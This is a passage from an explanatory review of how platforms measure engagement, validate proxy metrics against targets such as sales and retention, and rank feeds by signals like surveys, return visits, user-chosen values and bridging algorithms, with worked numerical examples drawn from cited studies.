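These models assume that creators adapt to what the platform rewards. Showing that they do so in practice requires evidence that certain posts get more engagement and that creators publish more of those posts as a result. Evidence of the first is much easier to find than evidence of the second.

American politicians are convenient to study because researchers have complete records of their posts. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports on a study in the *American Political Science Review* by Michael Kistner and colleagues, who examined millions of social media posts and emails from members of Congress. They found that attacks on opponents drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements, and that members' messages became more partisan and negative over the past decade.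 This shift is what one would expect if members had adapted to the higher engagement, but politics as a whole also became more divided over the same period, which could have had the same effect.

*Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to showing adaptation. The researchers used software to rate the incivility of all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009, and found that it rose by 23% over a decade. Uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets, and the more approval politicians received for them, the more uncivil their later tweets were. This is consistent with politicians learning from rewards. But a bitter dispute in Congress could also make followers more eager to like insults and politicians more eager to write them. Ruling this out would require randomly varying how much approval politicians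 get, which the researchers did not do.

High engagement does not always lead candidates to post more about the subjects that earn it. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed over 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Divisive subjects such as guns, abortion and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol earned much more engagement than the economy, health care or education. Yet candidates mostly wrote about the issues voters considered important. Even those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them.

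Part of the explanation is that repetition reduces the reward, so a candidate's tenth tweet about guns typically gains less engagement than the first. But divisive subjects usually still did better than voters' priorities even when candidates discussed them often, so something else must also hold candidates back. Ramaswamy and Bailey suggest that candidates want to seem authentic and electable, and need to stay aligned with their voters. A brand may face a similar constraint if a joke that earns many likes would make it look unserious.

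Both findings on Twitter could be right, since Frimer and colleagues studied tone while Ramaswamy and Bailey studied topics. A politician can keep talking about health care while becoming ruder about it. Changing topics might also lose a politician more support than changing tone.

In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking rewards some messages, teaches people what spreads and gradually changes the information available to everyone. The commentary presents no new data, but it identifies a gap in the feed experiments. When researchers switch one group to a chronological feed, both groups still see posts by people who have spent years learning what the ranked feed rewards. Any harm or benefit from that learning affects both groups, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

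The mix of posts on a platform can change even if no creator changes what they post. Suppose half the accounts post insults and half post recipes. If the insulting accounts gain followers while discouraged cooks stop posting, insults will make up a growing share of posts. Studies that follow the same politicians over time would miss this kind of change.

### Whom an engagement campaign reaches

Advertisers influence the loop when they tell a platform what their campaign is for. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Meta. Each time a user is due to see an advertisement, Meta runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The auction takes into account how much each advertiser is willing to pay, how likely the user is to take the action the advertiser wants,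 and the quality of the advertisement. Three of the five researchers work at Meta and a fourth works there part-time, so they know the system well but also have an interest in how it looks.

If an advertiser sets a campaign to maximise engagement, the software shows the advertisement more often to people who are likely to interact with it. Suppose one in five people in an audience habitually likes posts. These people like 10% of the advertisements they see and buy from 0.2% of them, while everyone else likes 1% and buys from 0.5%. The same advertisement reaches 10,000 people under two settings.

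| Campaign setting | People reached | Likes | Engagement rate by reach | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 10,000 habitual likers | 1,000 | 10% | 20 |
| Awareness | 2,000 habitual likers and 8,000 others | 280 | 2.8% | 44 |

The engagement setting more than triples the rate and halves the sales, even though the advertisement is the same. The sales figures depend on the assumption that habitual likers buy less than other people. Habitual likers might instead buy more, as people willing to like Burt's Bees did in the lip balm experiment, though liking one brand is different from liking everything. Either way, the higher rate reflects who saw the advertisement, not how good it was.

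The same process distorts comparisons between two advertisements. In an A/B test, the platform randomly divides the audience into a group that can see advertisement A and a group that can see B. The software then selects who in each group is shown the advertisement, and it may select different kinds of people for A than for B. Researchers call this divergent delivery. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) gives the example of a landscaper who tests an advertisement about beautiful gardens against one about sustainable gardens. The software might show the second mainly to people who care about nature, and these people may be more interested in the landscaper's services whichever advertisement they see.

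This can reverse the result. In the following example, the beauty advertisement works better with both nature lovers and craft lovers.

| | Beauty advertisement | Sustainability advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Nature lovers who click | 5% | 4% |
| Craft lovers who click | 2% | 0.5% |
| People shown the advertisement | 3,000 nature lovers, 7,000 craft lovers | 9,000 nature lovers, 1,000 craft lovers |
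| Total clicks | 150 + 140 = 290 | 360 + 5 = 365 |
| Click rate | 2.9% | 3.65% |

The sustainability advertisement appears to win because the software learned that craft lovers ignore it and stopped showing it to them. If the software had shown each advertisement to equal numbers of both groups, the beauty advertisement would have won by 3.5% to 2.25%. The landscaper cannot see this in the results, because Meta breaks them down by age and gender but not by the detailed interests its software uses.

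Burtch and colleagues measured how common such differences are in 181,890 A/B tests from spring 2025. They compared the advertisements' audiences on 86 characteristics, most of them numbers that Meta's software uses to summarise a user's behaviour. In 22% of the comparisons, the groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

The campaign's objective mattered even when both advertisements had the same audience, budget and goal. About 5% of comparisons exceeded the threshold in awareness campaigns, which aim to reach as many people as possible, compared with 14% in campaigns for conversions. The researchers attribute the difference to the software, which looks for the people most likely to take a particular action when a campaign requests one. An engagement objective should cause the same problem, but the researchers give no separate figure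 for it.

Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by asking for reach, fixing where the advertisements appear, changing only the advertisement between versions, and showing it to each person about once. Only three of more than 180,000 recent tests met Burtch and colleagues' strictest conditions, which suggests that hardly any advertisers work this way. No difference in those three tests exceeded the threshold, and the 17 such tests they found in older data had similar results.

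*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of how comments under advertisements affect people, took similar precautions. The researchers launched all the advertisements at once with equal budgets, and spent enough over several weeks to reach nearly everyone in the chosen audience, so the software had little choice over who saw them. Most brands could not afford this for a routine test, and Burtch and colleagues warn that even a careful set-up does not guarantee balance.

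Whether the imbalance matters depends on how the advertiser will use the answer. A landscaper who only wants more clicks from Meta can run the sustainability advertisement, since the software will keep finding people who respond to it. But software doesn't choose who sees the company's brochures and vans, so if the landscaper also redesigns those around sustainability, the less persuasive message will reach everyone who sees them.

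## How to test a proxy against its target

The click rates on the landscaper's two advertisements don't show how much work the campaign brought in. The most direct way to measure that is a lift test, which withholds the campaign from a random group of people and compares their purchases with everyone else's. Because the groups are random, loyal customers and habitual likers make up about the same proportion of each. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference in sales comes from the campaign.

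The comparison has to include everyone in the campaign group, even people who never saw the advertisement. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would bring back the selection effect, since the software picked the viewers. But if only half of the campaign group sees the advertisement, the average effect halves, and the test needs four times as many people to detect it. Some platforms avoid this by recording who in the control group would have seen the advertisement and comparing only those people with the viewers.

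### What a lift test costs

Advertisers usually want a test with 80% power at the 5% level. This means that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and only a 5% chance of reporting an effect if there is none. For an average such as spending per person, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. If spending has a standard deviation of $75 and the campaign raises it by $0.35, then n = 15.68 × (75 ÷ 0.35)², or about 720,000. For an engagement rate, the standard deviation follows from the rate itself, and detecting a rise from 3.0% to 3.3% takes about 53,000 people per group.

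These two effects are not the same relative size, because average spending in this example is $7.

| Effect to detect | Relative rise | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Spending from $7.00 to $7.35 | 5% | 720,000 |
| Spending from $7.00 to $7.70 | 10% | 180,000 |
| Engagement rate from 3.0% to 3.15% | 5% | 208,000 |
| Engagement rate from 3.0% to 3.3% | 10% | 53,000 |

To detect the same relative rise, the spending test needs about three and a half times as many people as the engagement test. Unlike the spending test, the engagement test can only compare two versions of a post, not a post with no post, because people who see no post have nothing to interact with.

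The spending figures describe a typical campaign in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), which analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. The campaign costs $0.14 per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. A $0.35 rise in customer spending per person therefore brings in $0.175 of gross profit, a 25% return on the cost of the campaign.

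With 720,000 people per group, the retailer can probably distinguish this campaign from one that had no effect, but distinguishing it from one that only broke even is much harder. Breaking even requires a rise of $0.28, so the test has to detect a difference of $0.07, a fifth of the original effect. That requires 25 times as many people, or 18 million per group. Advertising to 18 million people at $0.14 each would cost about $2.5 million, nearly as much as the $2.8 million spent on all 25 experiments.

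Only three of the 25 advertising experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports a median confidence interval for the return more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval 100 points wide, a measured return of 20% is consistent with anything from a 30% loss to a 70% gain.

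Skipping randomisation doesn't help. If the people who saw the advertisement would have spent 10% more than others anyway, a simple comparison would add that $0.70 difference to the extra $0.35 the advertisement caused. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products.

### Predicting lift from cheaper data

A platform that has run many lift tests can use them to estimate the lift of campaigns that nobody tested. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) used 2,226 experiments at Meta to train a model to predict how many extra conversions each dollar spent had caused. The model's inputs were each campaign's settings and results, including last-click conversions, which are purchases or other actions by people who had clicked on the advertisement within a set period.

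Last-click conversions alone overstated the lift by about a third on average, and about half of the last-click conversions in travel campaigns would have happened without the ads. But campaigns with more last-click conversions usually had more lift, so the model could learn how much to discount these conversions in each kind of campaign. It explained 88% of the variation in lift among campaigns not used to train it, while the raw count of last-click conversions over seven days explained 19%.

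The improvement in decisions was smaller. For an advertiser who counts a campaign as a success when its lift exceeds some threshold, the model gave a different result from the experiment in 8–12% of campaigns, and the raw count did so in 12–20%. The main benefit of the model was that it misclassified fewer failed campaigns as successes.

The method still depends on experiments. When trained on only 50 experiments, the model explained 37% of the variation. Its accuracy also fell to 72% for advertisers outside its training data, and to 60% when it used campaigns from 2019 to predict those from 2020. Gordon and colleagues had no data on likes or comments, so their results don't show that an engagement rate could replace last-click conversions.

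### Judging a proxy by past experiments

Platforms that run thousands of experiments can also check whether changes that raised a proxy raised its target. People who watch more of a video service are probably less likely to cancel, but that doesn't show that increasing viewing time would improve retention, the share of members who stay. As Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, highly engaged users are likely to stay whether or not raising engagement makes anyone else stay.

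Suppose that a service has tested four changes and measured their effects on two possible proxies and on retention.

| Change | Hours watched | Titles finished | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better search | +1% | +1% | +0.2 points |
| New artwork | +2% | +2% | +0.1 points |
| Autoplay | +4% | −1% | −0.4 points |
| Fewer emails | −1% | +0.5% | +0.1 points |

If the service had launched every change that raised hours watched, retention would have changed by 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.1 points. Launching every change that raised the number of titles finished would have added 0.4 points. Titles finished is therefore the better proxy here, even if hours watched more accurately predicts which individuals will cancel.

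Chou and colleagues at Netflix compared decision rules in this way. Using 123 past tests, they estimated that a new rule would have increased the total benefit to the company's main metric by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

Real experiments give only estimates of these effects, and errors in the estimates can make a useless proxy look good. If the group that gets a change happens to include slightly more enthusiasts, both viewing and retention will look higher there, even if the change did nothing. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) found that such shared errors exaggerated the link between a short-term and a long-term metric at Netflix, especially in small samples. Chou and colleagues address this by picking the winning version using data from some of the users and measuring its benefit in the others.

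The correlation between a proxy and its target across individuals is still somewhat informative. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 262 experiments and 69 possible proxies at the online retailer Zalando. Proxies whose errors were more strongly correlated with the target's also tended to track the target better across experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation between errors mostly reflects how the two metrics vary together across customers.

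Removing the shared error can make it harder to pick the best proxy. In Provenzano's example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the target and proxy B has 0.8, where covariance measures how closely a proxy and the target move together. Shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, for totals of 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the error gives the right values but shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. Ranking A above B as reliably as before would take 16 times as many experiments.

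A company with a small archive of experiments might therefore rank proxies better if it leaves the shared error in, though this wouldn't help it estimate how good each proxy is. Zalando's archive is only one case, and a few experiments dominate it, so for the typical proxy it contains about as much information as ten equally informative experiments. At companies where changes often raise clicks but reduce purchases, leaving the shared error in could make the ranking worse.

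The best proxy also depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, who tested their method on 307 experiments from a large recommender, define a proxy's quality as

quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the target. Noise is the variance of the error in measuring the proxy, and signal is the variance of its true effects across experiments. Suppose that titles finished has an r of 0.9 and eight times as much noise as signal. Its quality is then 0.9 ÷ √(1 + 8) = 0.3. If clicks have an r of 0.6 and 0.44 times as much noise as signal, their quality is 0.6 ÷ √(1 + 0.44) = 0.5. In an experiment with 100 times as many users, the noise falls to a hundredth of its previous level, and titles finished becomes the better proxy, with a quality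 of 0.87 compared with 0.60 for clicks.

If the experiment also measures the target, the company can combine it with the proxy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, worked out the best weights for a Netflix programme in which clicks were the proxy and plays the target. The best weight for plays rose from 48% with 5 million users per group to about 90% with 25 million. In simulations, relying on the proxy alone usually produced more false positives as experiments grew, because a large experiment can detect a tiny rise in clicks even when plays don't increase. Plays are themselves a form of engagement, so even a perfect blend would not show whether viewers benefited.

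### The conditions for a surrogate outcome

Medical researchers face the same problem when a disease takes years to kill. They sometimes measure a surrogate outcome, an early result that stands in for the one they care about. For example, trials of AIDS treatments have used the number of CD4 white blood cells as a surrogate for survival. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out formal criteria for a valid surrogate, which come down to three conditions:

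1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The surrogate predicts the target.
3. The treatment affects the target only through the surrogate, so that among patients with the same surrogate value, treated and untreated patients do equally well.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

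Clicks can fail as a surrogate for sales when an advertisement also changes how likely people are to buy after clicking. For example, a discount may attract more clicks and also make people more likely to buy once they reach the shop. A marketer who predicted sales from clicks alone would miss the second effect and underestimate how much the discount increases sales. The same method would overestimate the sales from a misleading headline.

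Researchers can combine several early outcomes into a surrogate index, hoping that together they capture every way a change affects the target. The index also requires the relationship between those outcomes and the target to be the same in the new experiment as in the older data. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) summarises an evaluation of such an index on 200 Netflix tests. Predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the results after 63 days 95% of the time, but when the index favoured launching a change, the later results supported the launch only 79% of the time. The 95% figure is probably higher because many changes had no clear effect at either point, which counts as agreement.

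### Groups in which a proxy misleads

A proxy can be right on average and wrong for some users. Longer viewing might mean that new users are finding things they like and that heavy users are about to burn out. PROXIMA is a method for finding such groups. It gives each proxy a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

C is the correlation between experiments' effects on the proxy and their effects on the long-term outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups in which the proxy moves in the direction opposite to the long-term outcome measured across all users.

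That definition of fragility does not quite match its purpose. Suppose a change raises overall retention but makes heavy users watch more and then leave. PROXIMA would not flag them, because their viewing time and overall retention both rose, even though viewing time was misleading for that group. It would flag them if they had watched less and left, although viewing time would have correctly indicated that retention fell among them. Comparing the proxy with the outcome within each group would fix this, but it requires enough people in each group to measure a slow and noisy outcome.

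Amudala tested PROXIMA on 80 simulated experiments made from two public datasets, one on advertising and one on short videos. Decisions based on early engagement agreed with decisions based on the long-term outcome about 98% of the time. But the long-term outcome favoured launching in 79 of the 80 experiments, so a rule that always launched would have done just as well. The test shows little about whether PROXIMA can identify a bad proxy before it causes a bad decision. A convincing test would need real experiments with many different changes, including some that did harm.

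### Predicting engagement with a chatbot

Companies can use a proxy for engagement itself. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta predicts whether a new version of its AI assistant will raise engagement before any user has tried it. The new version responds to 4,832 fixed test conversations. A classifier trained on records of real use then estimates how likely each response is to bring the user back within six hours. Finally, Meta combines the average of these estimates with other information, such as whether the new version runs on a more capable class of model, to predict the change in engagement over seven days.

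The researchers fixed the method and then checked it against eight later experiments containing 113 comparisons between versions.

| | Full method | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a clear rise or fall | 75 | 72 |
| Correct | 58 | 24 |
| Opposite to the real effect | 0 | 31 |
| No clear effect in the experiment | 17 | 17 |

All 31 of the classifier's reversed predictions came from comparisons between different classes of model. The full method corrected them mainly by using information about which class was more capable. When both versions used the same class, the full method was only slightly better than the classifier, and the difference could be due to chance. Meta mostly uses the method for these same-class comparisons, to decide which versions to test in a real experiment.

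Li and colleagues write, "Engagement is not user welfare." Someone may return within six hours because the assistant was helpful or because its first answer didn't work, and the classifier counts both as success. The experiments therefore validate the score as a proxy for engagement but don't show whether engagement is a good proxy for anything else. The researchers recommend using the score to decide what to test, but never to justify a launch.

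### The Bing bug that raised revenue

A change known to be bad is a useful test of a metric. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, ran such a test by accident when a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. Ron Kohavi and colleagues reported in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012) that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

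Bing cared about its share of all searches, so a rise in queries would normally have looked like progress. Kohavi and colleagues resolved the puzzle by splitting the number of queries per user into two parts:

queries per user = queries per session × sessions per user

Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. With worse results, the user might need 2.4 queries per session and come back for only 9.5 sessions. The total rises to 22.8 queries, although the user is working harder and returning less often. Kohavi and colleagues recommended judging changes by sessions per user, since people who find what they need should come back more often.

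Revenue, which many managers would call the target, was also misleading because the experiment measured it before dissatisfied users had time to switch to another search engine.

### Viewability and eye tracking

Some advertisers hope that attention will track sales more closely than interactions do. The simplest measure of attention is viewability. Under the usual industry standard, an advertisement is viewable if at least half of its pixels are on screen for one continuous second for display, or two for video. This shows that a person could have seen it. It makes sense to filter out advertisements that never appeared on screen, because they can't persuade anyone and they dilute lift tests. But viewability is little help in judging which advertisement works better, since a dull one and a brilliant one in the same place are about equally viewable.

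Eye tracking records where people look, usually with cameras and a panel of volunteers. Companies then train models to estimate attention for everyone else from signals such as an advertisement's size and time on screen. In 2025, IAB and the Media Rating Council, an American body that audits audience measurement, drew up attention guidelines that cover eye tracking, device signals, physiological measurements and surveys. Common definitions should make figures from different companies easier to compare, but they cannot establish that an extra second of attention increases sales.

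Answering that question takes the same evidence as it would for any other proxy, since people who look longer at an advertisement for running shoes may already be shopping for a pair. An eye-tracking panel is also far too small to measure an effect on sales. With 500 people per group and the spending figures above, the smallest effect a test could reliably detect is about $13 per person, almost twice what people spend on average. A company could instead run lift tests on many campaigns and check whether campaigns with higher estimated attention also had higher lift. The tests should include advertisements that hold attention by being shocking or hard to close, because attention is most likely to be misleading there.

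### When a system starts to optimise the proxy

All of these methods rely on future changes being similar to past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues, for example, assume that the true effects in every experiment come from the same distribution. They found no strong evidence against this in their archive, but adopting a proxy can make the assumption false. Before a company adopts one, its engineers propose changes for many reasons, and some happen to raise the proxy. Afterwards, they have a reason to raise it by any means, so even a carefully validated proxy can stop tracking its target, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

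In the example of the four changes, titles finished was a good proxy for retention. Suppose the service then trains its recommender to maximise titles finished. The recommender could learn to favour ten-minute cartoons over films, because people finish more of them. That metric might rise by 30%, although no past test had moved it by more than 2% and none had changed how long the titles were. The archive therefore contains no evidence of how such a change affects retention.

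Amudala recommends rechecking proxies periodically and continuing to measure long-term outcomes. One way to do both is to keep a random group of users on the old system for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. If the service holds back a million users and 80% of users normally stay, it could reliably detect a difference in retention of about 0.1 percentage points. This test would detect a recommender that drives people away, but not one that people keep using despite regretting it.

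## Ranking feeds by other signals

A held-back group can show that a new recommender drives people away, but designers have to change the score to change what the recommender optimises. Most proposals keep predicted interactions in the score and add a second signal that should better reflect the user's benefit. Some recent laws would let people avoid personal predictions altogether.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes what platforms had learned, based on public evidence and a workshop with industry and academic experts. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention. They also found that platforms could increase retention further by adding measures of quality and asking users about individual posts.

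### Predicted answers to surveys

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, as its engineering executive Cristos Goodrow explained in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Few viewers respond, so YouTube trains a model on their ratings to estimate how everyone else would have responded.

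A platform can add this estimate to the score as another term. In the earlier example, Post A, which the user would probably like, scored 0.12, and Post B, which invited replies, scored 0.23. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call Post A worth their time, and a 20% chance for Post B. If this prediction has a weight of 0.5, Post A scores 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.42 and Post B scores 0.23 + 0.10 = 0.33, so Post A moves to the top. The order changes only if the weight is above 0.275, so a platform that gives surveys a weight of 0.1 can truthfully say that it uses them and still show Post B first.

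*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, published by Meta in January 2026, describes a newer trial in which Meta asked viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's older rules inferred from behaviour that a video was a match, they were right 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers was right 63.2% of the time, and using it in ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. However, Meta was judging its own product, and someone absorbed in a quarrel might well say that it matched their interests.

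In 2020, according to The New York Times, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, then demoted posts that a model predicted they would call bad. People saw less of this material, but they also opened Facebook less often, and the company adopted a weaker version. Asking users what interests them seems able to improve a feed by the platform's own standards, but asking them what is good for the world may reduce how often they visit.

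Surveys are harder to game than likes. If a platform chooses one view in a thousand to ask about, an influencer who buys 600 fake viewers can expect fewer than one of them to see the survey. The model that predicts survey answers is easier to exploit because it relies partly on features of the post. If videos with calm titles tend to get five stars, creators can write calm titles for bad videos. Survey answers may also be unrepresentative, since users who are annoyed or in a hurry are probably more likely to skip the survey.

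### Rewarding the return visit

A platform can also reward whatever brings people back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai et al., 2023) describes a recommender that the Chinese video app Kuaishou built for this purpose. The system tries to minimise the time until the user next opens the app, so each session receives a penalty equal to the number of hours before the user returns. It also learns from immediate responses, because return times depend on many things besides the videos. In live tests, it increased retention and the number of daily users.

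Pursuing retention can reduce engagement at first. Meta's analysts reported in 2022 that when Facebook sent some users far fewer notifications, those users initially visited less. Their visits recovered over the following months, and eventually they used the app more than before, so a two-week experiment would have led Facebook to reject the change.

A retention measure counts a visit made out of habit the same as a visit the user is glad they made. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid a random group of American smartphone users to spend less time on social media. The group continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that much of their earlier use was habitual. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

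People may also stay on a platform because everyone else does, so it could have excellent retention even among users who wish that nobody used it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found that American students would have to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram on their own, but on average would have paid to have other students leave along with them.

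Creators cannot easily fake a return visit, but platforms can encourage one without improving anything. An app that counts consecutive days of use, and resets the count after a missed day, gives people a reason to open it even when they have no interest in what it will show them.

### Values that users choose

Platforms that use surveys and return visits still have to infer what people want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users say so directly. They built a feed using the same list of 19 values that Epstein and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, used to audit one.

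A language model labels the values that each post expresses. The user sets a weight for each value, and plainer words replace some of the psychological terms ("novelty" for "stimulation", for example). Software then combines the labels and weights into a score for each post, most simply with a weighted sum, and reorders the feed. If a user gives caring a weight of 2 and dominance a weight of −1, a post thanking a neighbour might score 3 for caring and 0 for dominance, for a total of 6. A post boasting about outbidding a rival at a charity auction might score 3 for caring and 4 for dominance, for a total of 2.

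The researchers tested this on people's own X feeds in two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants. In the first, they took each person's priorities from a questionnaire. In the second, participants adjusted the controls themselves and watched their feed change. Everyone then saw the reordered feed and X's original one, without labels, and had to identify which was which. Participants could tell them apart, though their accuracy fell as they combined more values, then levelled off. Some difficulty is to be expected because the list contains opposing values, such as achievement and caring, which tend to pull the feed in different directions when a user raises both.

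Across 188 reordered feeds, the average Kendall's tau between the new order and the engagement order was 0.06. Kendall's tau is the share of post pairs that two feeds put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.06 means that about 53% of pairs were in the same order and 47% were in opposite orders, so X's ranking of two posts barely predicted their ranking by the user's values.

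Shuffling the posts at random would give a tau of about zero, so the low tau does not show that the new feeds were better. The identification task does not show this either, since people can recognise a feed as the one they asked for and still find it dull. It also cannot show how much people would use such a feed over several weeks. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no measurable loss of engagement from demoting posts with anti-democratic attitudes, but that is a much narrower change.

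Cunningham and colleagues found that few users adjust ranking controls, though the choices of those who do agree well with quality measures and surveys. A platform could instead learn the weights from behaviour, an option that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues include. But if the system treated a user's angry replies as evidence that the user valued dominance, the feed would have the same problem as before.

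Creators trying to game the ranking would target the language model that labels posts. For example, they could open an insulting post with a sentence about compassion, and the model would still have to label the post correctly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge another risk, that a platform or government could use the method to force its own values on people.

One protection is to let outsiders supply the ranking algorithms. The social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to feed algorithms that other people have written. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, argues for encouraging such open systems, which separate the network from the software that ranks its content.

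### Bridging and prosocial ranking

Bridging algorithms favour content that appeals to people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, the programme in which X's users write notes adding context to posts and rate one another's notes. Its basic formula is

predicted rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software estimates all these quantities from the ratings alone, without labels for which side each rater is on. It then scores the note by its helpfulness term, which is what remains after slant has accounted for as much of the ratings as possible. In a simplified case, viewpoints are +1 or −1 and the first two terms are zero.

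| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from 90 people with viewpoint +1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from 10 people with viewpoint −1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average across all 100 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Helpfulness term | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Slant | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Note A wins a plain vote because most raters are on its side, but Note B wins the bridging comparison because both sides find it useful. A feed could likewise favor posts that both sides like, and Cunningham and colleagues found evidence that engagement from diverse users is a good sign of quality. An engagement rate doesn't measure this diversity, since it counts 100 likes the same whether they come from one camp or two.

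Researchers have also tested prosocial ranking, which promotes or demotes posts according to their expected effect on society. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour. People who saw fewer of these posts warmed to the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of them cooled by a similar amount. Because the researchers randomised exposure in both directions, the posts almost certainly caused these changes. It is unclear whether the effect would last beyond ten days.

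*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray et al., 2026) found smaller effects in a longer trial. It tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the same election, with 9,386 people who used the platforms on desktop computers. On average, the algorithms reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The changes in both hostility and use were therefore small. A platform with hundreds of millions of users might still consider such a small reduction in hostility worthwhile, because it would apply to all of them.

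Manipulating a bridging score requires accounts that appear to be on both sides. Someone could create fake accounts that rate content like ordinary partisans for a while, then use them all to approve a chosen post. This takes more work than buying likes. Creators could also score well without cheating by posting things nobody would object to. A feed ranked mainly by agreement might therefore favor uncontroversial posts, such as dog photos, over reporting that is unwelcome to one side, so bridging probably works better as one part of a score than as the whole score.

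### Users who change their own signals

Users can try to influence rankings without waiting for a platform to change the formula. Some already like posts they have little interest in, hoping that the recommender will show those posts to others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people who used platforms with recommendations, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Users have also organised movements to support creators they believe the algorithm suppresses, including authors from marginalised groups on TikTok.

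Fedorova and colleagues model when this works. Their recommender stores interactions in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Only some of the entries are known, so the recommender estimates the rest by keeping the strongest patterns and dropping the weak ones. If a minority's tastes form a weak pattern, the recommender drops that pattern and shows the minority what the majority likes.

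For example, say 100 readers each give a thriller a rating of 1, and ten other readers each give a poetry book a rating of 1. The strength of a pattern (its singular value) is √100 = 10 for the thriller and √10 ≈ 3.2 for the poetry. If the recommender keeps only patterns stronger than 4.5, it discards the evidence that anyone likes poetry. Now suppose half the thriller readers also rate the poetry book.

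| Rating the 50 thriller readers give the poetry book | Strength of the weaker pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | Poetry readers don't get poetry |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | Still too weak |
| 0.8 | 4.6 | Poetry readers get poetry, thriller readers still get thrillers |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | The 50 helpers get poetry too |

The helpers have to exaggerate their ratings enough to affect the recommendations, but not so much that the recommender classifies them as poetry lovers. Fedorova and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding a suitable rating, but it requires the group to share information about its members' tastes.

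The platform benefits too, even though its users mean to protest. If its goal is accuracy, its recommendations improve. If its goal is engagement, which is the sum of all ratings in the model, that sum rises from 110 to 150 in the example when the helpers give a rating of 0.8.

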